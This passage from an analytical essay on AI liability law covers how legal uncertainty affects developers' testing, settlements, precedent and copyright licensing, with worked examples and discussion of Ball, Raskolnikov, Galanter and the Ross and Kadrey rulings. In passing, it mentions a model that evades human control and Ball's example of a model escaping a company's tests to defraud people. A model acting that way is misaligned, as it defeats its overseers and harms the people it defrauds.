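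Uncertainty about detection has no such effect on a risk-neutral firm. If inspectors are equally likely to visit 10 percent or 30 percent of firms, it expects to pay the same as if they always visited 20 percent. The same goes for a penalty that varies for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct, such as the temperament of the judge. But the students in the experiment with fines avoided uncertain odds and fines even when the averages were the same, so a company run by people like them would dislike every kind of uncertainty.

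Firms can gain from unclear law when they need a cautious regulator's approval before they act. In the model, the percentage chance of approval equals the number of points by which the firm's plan exceeds what the regulator thinks the law requires. If the requirement is certain to be 60, a plan that scores 60 has no chance. If the requirement is equally likely to be 40 or 80, the same plan has a 20 percent chance when the regulator settles on 40 and none when it settles on 80, so its overall chance is 10 percent. This does not apply to a developer that can release an AI model without approval and face lawsuits only afterwards.

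Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes. Governments were then rewriting the rules on how multinationals move profits between countries, so the uncertainty was real, but businesses could say yes without actually paying more tax. Their answers could also have a simpler explanation, that managers dislike risk or fear bankruptcy, which Baker and Raskolnikov accept may apply to some firms.

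AI developers probably do face targeted enforcement. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive damages, and in practice awards for pain and suffering, depend on how badly a judge or jury thinks the defendant behaved, which gives lawyers a reason to choose the worst cases. But the model measures the firm's costs rather than its precautions, and doubt can increase both. If each point of testing in the example cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, the developer would do 80 points of testing under doubt, at a cost of 32, and 60 points under a clear requirement of 60, at a cost of 24. And if enforcers treated small and large violations alike, as they do in Calfee and Craswell's model, more doubt could either raise or lower the firm's costs.

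### Clearer law and stronger legal positions

A separate article, Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), gives some reason to think that clearer law also changes what firms do. For many legal rules, nobody knows how much precaution is best for society, so Raskolnikov treated a firm's conduct as more compliant the more likely it was to count as lawful.

His main example comes from tax law. A company will gain $100 million if it can sell a business tax-free, but to qualify it must transfer "substantially all" of its assets to the buyer, and transferring more than it wants to is costly. Its lawyers' best guess is that the phrase means 60 percent. They think the figure probably lies between 50 and 70 percent, and almost certainly between 40 and 80. The company's expected gain from transferring a share x is

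G(x) = b × F(x) − C(x)

where b is the benefit, F(x) the chance that x is enough, and C(x) the cost. F(x) stays close to zero for small transfers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. The clearer the law, the steeper the climb, so a little extra effort in the middle buys a lot of extra safety from challenge.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that gains 100 from releasing a model only if a court later accepts its testing. Suppose each point of testing now costs 0.9. If courts clearly require 60 points, the developer does 60 and keeps 46. If they may require 55 or 65, it does 65 to be safe and keeps 41.5. If they may require 30 or 90, doing 90 would leave it only 19, while doing 30 gives it an even chance of success and an average gain of 23, so it does 30. Slight uncertainty therefore makes this developer test a little more, as Calfee and Craswell would expect,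 but wide uncertainty makes it choose a level of testing that is as likely to be illegal as legal.

Raskolnikov ran simulations of his own model and reran Calfee and Craswell's. In both, greater certainty generally led firms to take positions that were more likely to be lawful, and it typically increased their gains. The finding about lawfulness also held under several other probability curves. He acknowledges that simulations are not a proof. He also assumes that an authority will examine every position. That assumption suits a large tax-free sale better than harm from an AI model, because the victim may never learn which model was involved.

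Greater compliance does not necessarily mean greater safety, since a law can require too little. Raskolnikov suggests that a firm's private gain might be a reasonable yardstick where its conduct is unlikely to hurt outsiders. That yardstick fits frontier AI poorly, because much of the worry is about harm to people who have no dealings with the developer.

Raskolnikov also describes how legal advice can weaken a vague rule. Lawyers often converge on a common reading of a new vague term, even if the government has said nothing. Clients then press them to accept slightly less as sufficient because it costs less, and the accepted reading weakens over time. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected industry custom to have the opposite effect, with each new safeguard making laggards easier to sue. Which effect is stronger for AI may depend on how often courts rule, since a string of judgments against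 laggards would make it harder for lawyers to approve a weaker reading. Raskolnikov thinks a regulator can stop the decline either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still unclear, so that nobody treats the lawyers' consensus as settled.

### Test results as evidence

Liability can also affect how much a developer learns about its own models. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but thinks the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the risk of being sued adds another. A written finding that a model can cause a certain harm helps a claimant prove that it did, and shows that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation. Litigation over toxic substances has followed this pattern for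 decades.

A developer could lose by running a useful test. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw that will cause harm of 100. A test that costs 1 will find the flaw, and a repair that costs 10 will halve the expected harm. Without the test, the average harm per model is 10. With it, the average total cost of testing, repairs and remaining harm is 7, so the test is worth running.

Now suppose that without the test, victims of a flawed model win 30 percent of the time, because they cannot show what went wrong or that the developer should have known. The developer expects to pay 3. If it runs the test and the repaired model still causes harm, the victims can use the developer's own report as evidence. They then win 90 percent of the time, and the court doubles the award to punish the developer for releasing a model it knew to be flawed. Running the test raises the developer's expected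 cost to 11, so it is better off not testing.

Ramakrishnan thinks any system that makes companies pay for harm will have some effect of this kind, however clear the law is. Legal uncertainty can make it worse. If the law listed the tests that a careful developer must run, a record of having run them would mostly help the developer's defence. When nobody knows what reasonable care requires, one jury might take the same record as evidence that the company was diligent, and another as evidence that it knew of the danger and went ahead. Baker and Raskolnikov's result adds to the worry, since a record of ignored warnings makes a violation look serious enough to pursue.

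Strict liability would not solve the problem. Proof that the company knew the risk would still tend to increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model can cause harm would also become more damaging, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing it had taken care. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a major loss, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

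Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for other dangerous products. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also fear lawsuits, but federal agencies can order them to test, report or recall. Recent statutes in California and New York narrow the difference by requiring frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, but in his view regulation of AI development is still weak. Society also depends heavily on developers to find out what their models can do, because they have most of the expertise and the only full access. Some of the most serious dangers, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood, and few others could find them if developers stopped looking.

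### Standards written in court

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball objects that tort law would leave the first substantive standards for frontier developers to judges and juries with no particular knowledge of the subject. The topics would also be accidental, because courts can rule only on the disputes people bring to them. The early record partly supports this. Many of the first tort suits against AI developers concern chatbots and suicide, so courts will probably decide what care a company owes a distressed user well before they decide what it should do about biological weapons.

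Ball also points out that courts produce little precedent because so few tort cases reach trial. Legal doubt can therefore last for years even while companies pay claims. He fears that a single bad ruling could still set the American AI industry back by more than a month in its competition with China. These two concerns are in tension, since a system that seldom produces rulings will seldom produce bad ones, but each ruling also matters more when there are few others to balance it. His concern here is the pace of development rather than safety, and a ruling that delayed a dangerous release might be a good one.

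Ball also argues that claimants tend to sue the defendant with the most money, who may not be the most to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. A company that expects people to sue it because it is rich has less reason to spend money on safety.

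Ball supports this with the history of American product liability. Courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers in the mid-twentieth century, and by the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get insurance. Ball attributes this to the uncertainty that the liability system created. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries. In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, unpredictable awards do not matter to a risk-neutral firm, but the insurance crisis suggests that real firms and insurers do care about them. Ball accepts that later reforms made the system more predictable. He also accepts that courts can adapt to harms as they appear, and he often prefers this to laws written for hypothetical risks.

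Ball objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model, and he would protect them from those claims in exchange for certification by a private body. He would keep them liable in some other cases, such as when a model escapes from a company's own tests and defrauds people. He compares AI to the telephone network, where the victims of a fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is less convincing when a model writes the fraudster's script, because the phone company only carries the call.

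Slow courts create a further danger. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball says that courts "do move", though slowly, and calls waiting for them the riskiest course for AI developers. Ramakrishnan describes what a developer might do if it had caused a disaster large enough to bankrupt it but the judgment was still years away. With little left to lose, it might take large new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For a frontier developer, that could mean racing even faster towards more powerful models.

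### How far negligence law rewards testing

The main reply to the argument about evidence is that a developer can also be found negligent for not testing. Adam Raine's family and several other families and estates have accused OpenAI of cutting its safety testing short. If a jury treats missing tests as carelessness, skipping them can cost a developer more than running them. In the earlier calculation, suppose that victims win 90 percent of the time when the developer did not test and 10 percent of the time when it tested and made the repair, with no punitive damages in either case. Not testing now costs the developer 9 and testing costs 2.5, so it runs the test.

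The result therefore depends on whether juries treat a test report mainly as proof of care or mainly as proof of knowledge. The reply is strong for a familiar danger, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because a company with no test results will look careless. It is weaker for research into dangers that nobody has yet shown to be real. A jury is unlikely to fault a developer for not running an experiment that no other company had thought of, but a disturbing result from that experiment could be powerful evidence against the developer later. An employee's written objection to a release likewise helps the company if its managers act on it and the claimants if they don't.

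Lawsuits can also reveal information that companies would have kept private. Claimants under a negligence rule have reason to investigate a company's procedures and internal arguments, because they do best by showing what it did wrong. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits had helped to start car recalls, and studies suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. Liability may therefore lead developers to write less down, but also make the public more likely to see what they did write.

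Ball objects to the cost of lawsuits, citing estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A commenter on his newsletter essay replied that legal costs also make it harder for injured people to enforce their rights, and will usually hurt them more than the developer. The commenter thought it would be better to make litigation cheaper. If high costs keep most victims out of court, developers have less to fear from their own test reports, but they also have less reason to prevent the harm.

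The same reader objected to Ball's suggestion that contracts should allocate risk. Someone injured by a stranger's use of a model has no contract with the developer and, without a legal claim, would bear the loss despite being least able to prevent it. Ball concedes that his contract scheme would not cover catastrophes. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

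Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to increase liability for developers that fail to investigate risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had employed no such experts. He doubts these changes would be enough, because the harms that most need investigating may be too large for any company to pay for.

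## The view that unclear law mainly shifts bargaining power

The third view concerns who gains from unclear law, whereas the first two concern how careful a developer is. A lawsuit over an open legal question usually takes longer, costs more and is harder to predict than one over a settled question, and some parties can bear this better than others. On this view, a developer will test its models about as much under an unclear rule as under a clear one, but it may pay less to people with claims against it and have more say in what the rule becomes.

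Bargaining power also affects care, because a developer that can settle cheaply has less reason to be careful. The bargaining-power view fits copyright disputes best, because those disputes are mostly about how to divide the money a developer makes from other people's work.

### Who can wait and who can pay

In the early 1980s, American judges and law schools were promoting settlement as a cheaper and friendlier alternative to trial. The Yale law professor Owen Fiss objected in *Against Settlement* (1984). He criticised economists, Shavell among them, for treating a settlement as a product of the two sides' predictions about a trial, and argued that it also depends on how much money each side can spend on the lawsuit. A poorer party may be unable to gather the information it needs to predict the result, may need money immediately and so accept less than the claim is worth, or may be unable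 to pay for the case at all. The other side can raise that cost, for example by demanding large numbers of documents.

A claimant that needs money soon will accept a lower settlement. In the earlier example, the stake is $100 million, the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning and a trial costs each side $5 million, so the settlement range is $45 million to $55 million. If the trial is three years away and both sides can borrow at 5 percent a year, the range in today's money is about $39 million to $47.5 million, with a midpoint of $43 million. If the claimant has to borrow at 20 percent while the defendant still borrows at 5 percent, the claimant's minimum drops to $26 million and the midpoint to about $37 million. Interest on the award would reduce this disadvantage. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information* (2014) notes that without such interest the claimant prefers to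 settle early and the defendant prefers to wait, while with interest at a suitable rate neither minds when they settle. But a rate that suits a large company may be far too low for a claimant that urgently needs cash.

Fiss also argued that a defendant can work out what a trial would cost the claimant and lower its offer by that amount. This works only if the defendant can push the claimant down to the lowest amount it would accept. If an open legal question raises each side's trial costs from $5 million to $20 million, the range of settlements both sides would accept widens to $30 million to $70 million, but its midpoint stays at $50 million. Higher costs hurt the claimant only if it is the weaker negotiator, or if it can't raise the $20 million and the defendant knows it.

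Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can pay for some of these cases. Fiss thought this only moved the power to exploit a poor claimant from the defendant to the lawyer, who demands a large share. He accepted that rich defendants sometimes face financial pressure too, but doubted that this happens often. Such pressure may be more common among AI developers. A developer might need a publisher's archive for a model it is about to train, or want to settle a large claim before it goes public. A newspaper group or record company may be better able to wait than a family suing over a chatbot.

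When a defendant breaks up a group of claimants by settling with some of them, a claimant may gain too. Rutkowski and Stremitzer (2026), in *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs*, found that when the claimants make the offers, one well-placed claimant can take most of the gain at the others' expense. Similarly, a large publisher that settled early with a developer could do well while making it harder for smaller publishers to continue the case.

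In a class action, a few representatives act for a group whose members may never have met, and a judge has to approve any settlement. Fiss observed that the judge cannot find out whether all the members agree. The judge instead compares the settlement with the result that a trial might have produced, while both sides' lawyers defend the deal they made. Unclear law makes that comparison harder in settlements such as Anthropic's 2025 deal with a class of book authors.

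### Who shapes the rule

The law professor Galanter (1974) described a longer-term advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished "one-shotters" who go to court only occasionally, such as injured drivers or divorcing spouses, from "repeat players" that expect many similar disputes, such as insurance companies. In his strict definition, a repeat player has little at stake in any single case and can pursue its long-run interests. He saw the two types as ends of a scale, with many parties in between.

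Repeat players have several advantages. They write the contracts and keep the records that later become evidence. They have specialist lawyers and get to know the court staff. They can risk a heavy loss in one case because their results average out over many. They also gain from a reputation for refusing to back down, and they can lobby for laws that favour them.

A repeat player's main advantage here is that it can care about the legal rule a case sets as well as the money. It can settle cases that seem likely to produce a bad ruling for it and fight those likely to produce a good one. A one-shotter has little reason to care about future cases and will usually take the money. Galanter therefore expected that the rulings guiding later cases would tend to favour repeat players, even if every judge were impartial.

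His main example came from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act let dealers sue manufacturers for unfair treatment, but it was unclear what counted as unfair. To get rulings that would guide their staff, the manufacturers could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could settle when the facts favoured the dealer, and defend or appeal when the facts favoured them. Their lawyers improved the same arguments from case to case and could get the company to change its record-keeping to prepare for future suits. As a result, the manufacturers won a series of favourable rulings.

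Galanter called his essay speculative and listed several limits. Only a small fraction of lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rule is. Judges have their own views and traditions, and a company's lawyers may put their careers ahead of its long-run interests. Some claimants want a public ruling more than money and will not settle. A one-shotter with enough resources can be a dangerous opponent, because it will not deal with the other side again and so can threaten as much damage as possible. Twenty-five years later, Lempert wrote in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that being a repeat player was important in litigation, and that it was still unclear whether the "haves" came out ahead in court.

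Frontier developers are repeat players, since they expect many suits over training data and harmful outputs. Many of their opponents are too. Large publishers and record companies own thousands of works and may sue several developers, so they also care about the rule a court sets. Lawyers who represent one injured family after another have a similar interest, but each family is a one-shotter, and the family decides whether to accept a settlement. Galanter's theory therefore predicts more bias in rulings about injuries to individuals than in rulings about copyright.

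Fiss also objected that when the two sides settle, the court loses its chance to say what the law means. He thought parties could make peace "while leaving justice undone". He did not want to force anyone to go to trial, but he thought courts should stop encouraging settlement as a general policy.

Hua and Spier (2005), in *Information and Externalities in Sequential Litigation*, reached a related conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a person sues over an accident and may later suffer similar accidents caused by other people, who adjust their precautions to what they learn from the first case. Hua and Spier found that the plaintiff and the first defendant, even jointly, have too little incentive to produce this public information. If a developer and an injured user went to trial over how much testing is reasonable, every other developer would learn from the ruling, but only the two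 of them would pay for the trial.

Supporters of settlement could reply that ordinary car accidents should settle and important cases should go to judgment. Fiss doubted that anyone could sort them in advance, because the reasons to want a judgment, such as unequal wealth or the need for an authoritative ruling, can arise in any kind of case. Galanter's argument is a bigger problem for Fiss, because if companies choose which cases reach a judge, more rulings may mean more rulings in the companies' favour.

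### Adding precedent to the settlement formula

A defendant that cares about later cases has to consider what will follow each possible ending of the present one. Let L be the cost of the suits that will follow if it loses at trial, V the cost of those that will follow if it wins, and T the cost of those that will follow if it settles. The most it will pay is then

defendant's maximum = pD × W + kD + [pD × L + (1 − pD) × V − T]

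The part in square brackets is the extra cost that it expects from later claimants if it goes to trial instead of settling.

In the example, the developer would pay up to $55 million if no other cases were coming. Suppose instead that a loss at trial would draw four further suits costing the developer $50 million each, a win would draw none, and a settlement would draw one. A trial would then cost the developer $155 million on average: the original $55 million, plus an even chance of another $200 million. Settling would cost the developer $50 million on top of the payment to the claimant, so it would pay the claimant up to $105 million. The claimant would still accept $45 million. The midpoint of the range rises from $50 million to $75 million, although the claimant's own case is no stronger, because the claimant can charge for sparing the developer a possible bad ruling.

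If a settlement would also prompt four other lawsuits, the developer would face $200 million in later costs even if it paid the claimant nothing. That is more than a trial costs on average, so the developer would not settle for any amount.

| Later suits after a settlement | Developer's maximum | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|
| None | $155m | $45m to $155m |
| One | $105m | $45m to $105m |
| Two | $55m | $45m to $55m |
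| Three | $5m | none |
| Four | below zero | none |

The same fear of later suits can therefore make a developer pay far more than the case is worth or refuse to pay anything. The choice depends on how many people would see the settlement as an invitation to sue, so the developer has good reason to keep the terms secret. Galanter noted that lawyers who handle similar claims often share settlement terms, which makes a settlement work somewhat like a precedent.

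Offering to settle with the first claimants can also backfire. *A dynamic model of lawsuit joinder and settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2011) models two possible claimants who could save money, or improve their chances, by combining their suits. Some file early, while others wait and file only if they see somebody else do so. When the defendant can make early offers to discourage further suits, the offers set off a "gold rush" of cases.

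Che and Yi (1993), in *The Role of Precedents in Repeated Litigation*, studied a defendant that faces one claimant after another, where a ruling in an early case carries over to later ones. Each claimant knows more about its own claim than the defendant does. The defendant has reasons to go to trial that it would not have in a single dispute. It can learn how much courts are likely to award, and it may win a favourable precedent against a weak claimant. This is close to Galanter's account of the car manufacturers, except that in Che and Yi's model the defendant has to find out which claimants are weak.

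Bernhardt and Lee (2014), in *Trial Incentives in Sequential Litigation*, asked whether precedent alone could cause a trial. In their basic model, the defendant and the first claimant agree about the claimant's chances, so they would always settle if no other cases were coming. The first case goes to trial in this model only if a win for the defendant would discourage later claimants from filing, a settlement would not, and the saving from discouraging them is greater than both sides' costs of the first trial.

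Their model also corrects a simplification in the example above, where each later suit costs $50 million whatever happened in the first case. In reality, a loss for the developer would encourage later claimants to ask for more. Suppose a loss raises each later claimant's chance of winning $100 million from 50 to 80 percent, and a win lowers it to 20 percent. Each later case costs each side $20 million to prepare and another $5 million to try, and the developer can settle for the least the claimant would accept.

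If the developer settles the first case, each later claim costs it $65 million, of which $45 million is the payment and $20 million is preparation. If it loses at trial, each later claim costs $95 million. If it wins, later claims cost nothing, because nobody would spend $25 million for an average award of $20 million. The average cost after a trial is $47.5 million, which saves the developer $17.5 million on each later claim. Over four later claims it saves $70 million, while trying the first case costs the two sides only $10 million, so they go to trial even though they agree on every figure.

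Bernhardt and Lee describe these conditions as plausible but demanding. If the award were $300 million, even a 20 percent chance of winning it would be worth $60 million, so a defendant's win would deter nobody. A developer facing copyright claims over very large numbers of works could be in that position. It would also need more than one victory, because a US trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. A loss can draw more suits. By 1986, asbestos cases made up 44 percent of product liability suits in US federal courts, and according to a RAND analysis cited by Bernhardt and Lee, earlier claimants' successes had probably encouraged people to file.

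### When unequal stakes cancel out

A claimant may also expect to make similar claims against others. A patent holder that wins against one company can demand payment from every other company using its invention, so it may have much more at stake than the company it sues. An influential 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein suggested that such unequal stakes would lead to more trials. *Bargaining in the shadow of precedent* (Marco and Walsh, 2006) challenged this by including the licences that both sides give up when they go to court.

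Suppose a patent is worth $100 million in total to ten companies of equal size. Everyone thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being valid, and a trial would cost each side $5 million. A single company has $10 million at stake, so it will pay at most $10 million to avoid a trial, which is half its stake plus its trial costs. The patent holder expects $50 million from a ruling that binds everyone, or $45 million after costs, so it seems that they cannot settle.

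But if all ten companies already pay royalties that reflect the even chance that the patent is valid, the holder is receiving $50 million without a trial. A ruling would change that to either $100 million or nothing, and the holder would have spent $5 million to find out. It does better to keep its licences. Marco and Walsh showed that when everyone negotiates royalties with a possible ruling in mind, the inequality drops out. The holder sues only if

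(holder's estimate − users' average estimate) × total value > holder's costs + users' average costs

This test is nearly the same as in a two-party dispute. With these figures, the holder's confidence must exceed the users' average confidence by more than ten percentage points.

Unequal stakes still affect the price. A small user can often negotiate a lower rate, because suing it would put the royalties from larger users at risk. It is less able to do so if its legal costs would be high compared with its stake. In Priest and Klein's model, equal stakes push the share of trials that patent holders win towards 50 percent, and unequal stakes can push it away. The evidence is mixed. Marco and Walsh cite one study of patent cases that found unequal stakes pushing the share away from 50 percent, and another, by Marco, that found equal stakes pushing it towards 50 percent.

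If the model holds for AI licensing, a publisher with several paying AI licensees will hesitate to sue one more developer over fair use, because a loss could make all its licences worthless. A publisher with no licence income has much less to lose. Marco and Walsh also assumed that a company either takes a licence or goes straight to trial, so nobody uses the invention without paying. But AI developers often trained on published material before anyone had agreed a price, so the income that should have made claimants cautious did not yet exist. Priest and Klein's prediction of more trials may therefore describe the early copyright cases better.

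### Safety measures as a way to shape the law

Developers can also influence an unsettled rule before any court or legislature decides it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies do this partly through their safety measures. They build on a 2003 distinction by the legal scholar Tim Wu between two ways companies can reduce the burden of a law. Companies can avoid the law by arranging their conduct so that it falls outside the law or is harder to detect, or they can try to change the law. Wu thought of the second mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge also include technical work. They used company blog posts, safety frameworks and responses to government consultations to compare the benefit companies claimed for each technique with the effect it could have on regulation.

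Some of their examples of avoidance concern data. Training a model on text or images generated by another model may let a developer argue that it did not copy anyone's work. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy techniques that keep data on users' devices would make it hard to comply with proposed rules on access to datasets.

Yew and Judge's argument about changing the law depends most on safety tests. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that the government should help to develop it. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responding to the California safety bill SB 1047, wrote that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Meanwhile, both companies' safety frameworks described their own tests as strong or scientific evidence of what a model could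 do. Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present the tests as reliable enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding rules, and then fund research that makes the voluntary system look more credible. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all helped to pay for a fund for independent safety research.

The evidence shows that companies made these arguments, but not that the arguments changed the law. The clearest match between a request and a result is on open-source software, which Google asked the EU to leave outside the AI Act. The final Act exempted many open-source systems, though other supporters of open source wanted this too. The evidence is weakest for alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Yew and Judge suggest that when one model supervises another, it becomes harder to say which person is responsible for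 a failure, but they do not cite a case in which a developer escaped liability this way. Voluntary frameworks did not stop California and New York from passing laws that require safety protocols, though they may have influenced what those laws require.

The same conduct fits a sincere motive. Someone who believes that safety tests are unreliable would pay for research to improve them, publish a provisional framework and warn legislators against writing today's tests into law. Amodei's response on SB 1047 also described benefits of pushing AI companies to develop this science, which a company trying only to avoid regulation would have little reason to mention. Yew and Judge argue that officials should also consider how a safety measure affects regulation, including when a company asks for legal protection in return for publishing reports, as some bills would allow. They do not claim that the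 measures fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere.

A company's position on a specific law is weak evidence of its motive. It may oppose a bill because it believes the bill's tests are badly designed. It may support one that requires what it already does, since complying would add little expense and might burden its rivals more. Spending on safety work that no regulator or customer will ever see is better evidence of sincerity, but outsiders rarely learn about it. Internal emails and test records would also help. Claimants can sometimes get these through discovery, but few will become public if the case settles early.

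## Whether doubt about copyright produces data licences or delays them

Copyright is the clearest test of the three views because developers and publishers announce many of their data licences and litigate in public. If unclear law makes developers careful, they will buy licences for material they may be entitled to use for free. If unclear law discourages precautions, they will avoid licences that could later count against them in court. If it mainly shifts bargaining power, the money will go to owners who can afford a long lawsuit, and prices will change with court rulings.

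### How a licence becomes evidence

A US court deciding whether copying was fair use first considers the purpose of the copying. The copier has a better case if it did something new with the work, which lawyers call a transformative use, than if it used the work for much the same purpose as the original. Copying a factual work is easier to defend than copying a novel, and copying a little is easier than copying everything. Finally, the court considers harm to the market for the original, including markets the owner might reasonably enter later. Courts tend to give the most weight to purpose and market harm.

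Counting lost fees as market harm can be circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if courts counted every lost fee, the market factor would always favour the owner. But the court is trying to decide whether the owner was entitled to a fee. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, tried to avoid this circularity by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It counted the fees lost when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences for many publishers, already offered one for photocopying.

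Under that test, one company's decision to buy a licence can weaken another company's defence. The law professor James Gibson described how this happens in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). If a documentary shows a poster in the background, the use is probably fair, but the film-maker can't be sure. A licence is cheap and a lawsuit could ruin the film, so the film-maker pays. When enough film-makers pay, courts see an established market for such licences and become more likely to treat unpaid use as harmful. Gibson called this rights accretion, in which owners' rights grow without new legislation or a successful lawsuit.

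The settlement formula shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a publisher has a $100 million claim against each of five developers, a trial would cost each side $5 million, and everyone agrees at first that the publisher has a 30 percent chance of winning. Suppose also that each licence raises the publisher's chance against the next developer by five percentage points, because the licence helps to show that a licensing market exists.

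| Developer | Publisher's chance of winning | Settlement range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | $25m to $35m | $30m |
| Second | 35% | $30m to $40m | $35m |
| Third | 40% | $35m to $45m | $40m |
| Fourth | 45% | $40m to $50m | $45m |
| Fifth | 50% | $45m to $55m | $50m |

The fifth developer pays $20 million more than the first, although all five did the same thing and no court has ruled. The publisher has good reason to give the first developer a discount, because the first licence adds $5 million to the price of each of the other four.

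After a 2025 ruling that the developer had to show there was no licensing market, the Copyright Clearance Center commented that the regular announcement of new agreements would make it harder for defendants to do so. The Center earns money from licences, so it is not neutral, but its reasoning is the same as Gibson's.

Rights accretion can also delay licences, because signing one weakens a developer's defence against other publishers. Suppose the first developer has copied from ten publishers with identical claims. A licence from one would raise each of the other nine's chances of winning by five percentage points, which would cost the developer $45 million on average. The developer would pay at most $35 million to avoid a trial with the first publisher, so it wouldn't buy the licence at any price. Similarly, a company may avoid sensible safety tests because they would create evidence against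 it. Once a developer has signed several licences, though, one more does little harm to its defence, so it has less reason to stop buying.

Meta's fair use strategy gave it a reason not to license books. An engineering director warned that if the company licensed a single book, it could no longer rely on that strategy, according to messages that emerged from a lawsuit by book authors and that *The Atlantic* reported in 2025. Cost and delay also put Meta off. One researcher thought the prices unreasonably high, and another complaint was that sellers took weeks to deliver the data.

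A developer can draft a contract to make it weaker evidence of a market in training rights, for example by buying a live news feed or the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers, rather than training rights by name. This may be why some companies announce "partnerships", although the word is also better publicity than "licence".

The circle also depends on whether licensing at scale is practical. If millions of people own the material and nobody can find them all, there is no market for unlicensed training to harm. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (2025) argues that publishers, at least, can license their works through ordinary deals. Owners who make licences easy to buy earn fees and also weaken the argument that licensing is impractical.

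### Two trial courts disagree

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* began in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's decision. Ross was a start-up that wanted to answer lawyers' plain-English questions with passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy freely. To train its system, Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages labelled great were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

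In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought a jury should decide whether Ross's copying of the headnotes was fair use. In February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of its copyright claim without a jury (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). He gave more weight to the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market, which favoured Thomson Reuters, than to the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied, which favoured Ross.

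Bibas found harm to the market for legal research, where Ross meant to compete with Westlaw, and to a potential market in data for training legal AI. He called the potential market "obvious" in a passage quoted by Sookman (2025) in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*. In 2023 he had doubted whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes for that purpose, but by 2025 he thought it enough that the market might develop. The law firm Skadden, in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), explained that Ross lost the point because it had not produced enough evidence that there was no such market. This matters for bargaining because doubt about whether a market will develop counts against the developer.

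The judge reached different answers less than a year and a half apart, with the same parties and nearly the same record. A developer that asked its lawyers in 2024 for the chance of losing a training case could not have expected a precise answer. The second ruling raised the estimated chance of losing most for developers whose products compete directly with what they copied. The law firm Klehr Harrison noted in *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects* that the ruling also helped owners in other AI suits, because it was the first decision to recognise a market in training licences.

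Four months later a court in San Francisco took the opposite view of that market. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences but found that publishers often did not hold the training rights to their authors' work. It later downloaded books from pirate libraries instead.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. He thought training was highly transformative, and he considered three ways it might harm the market for the plaintiffs' books. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but the evidence showed that it could not be made to produce more than about 50 words of any of them. The second was the loss of licence fees for training, which he refused to count because he found the argument circular. The third was market dilution, in which a model floods the market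 with competing books. He thought this argument would often win, but the plaintiffs had barely raised it and offered no useful evidence for it.

Chhabria stressed that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He thought that developers would need permission in many cases, and that if copyrighted works were as valuable to them as they said, they would find a way to pay. The plaintiffs had proposed a class action, but the court had not certified a class, so the decision bound only the thirteen of them. Meta won, but later claimants could see from the decision which argument to prepare. Two days earlier, another judge in the same district had also refused to count lost training fees, in a case against Anthropic.

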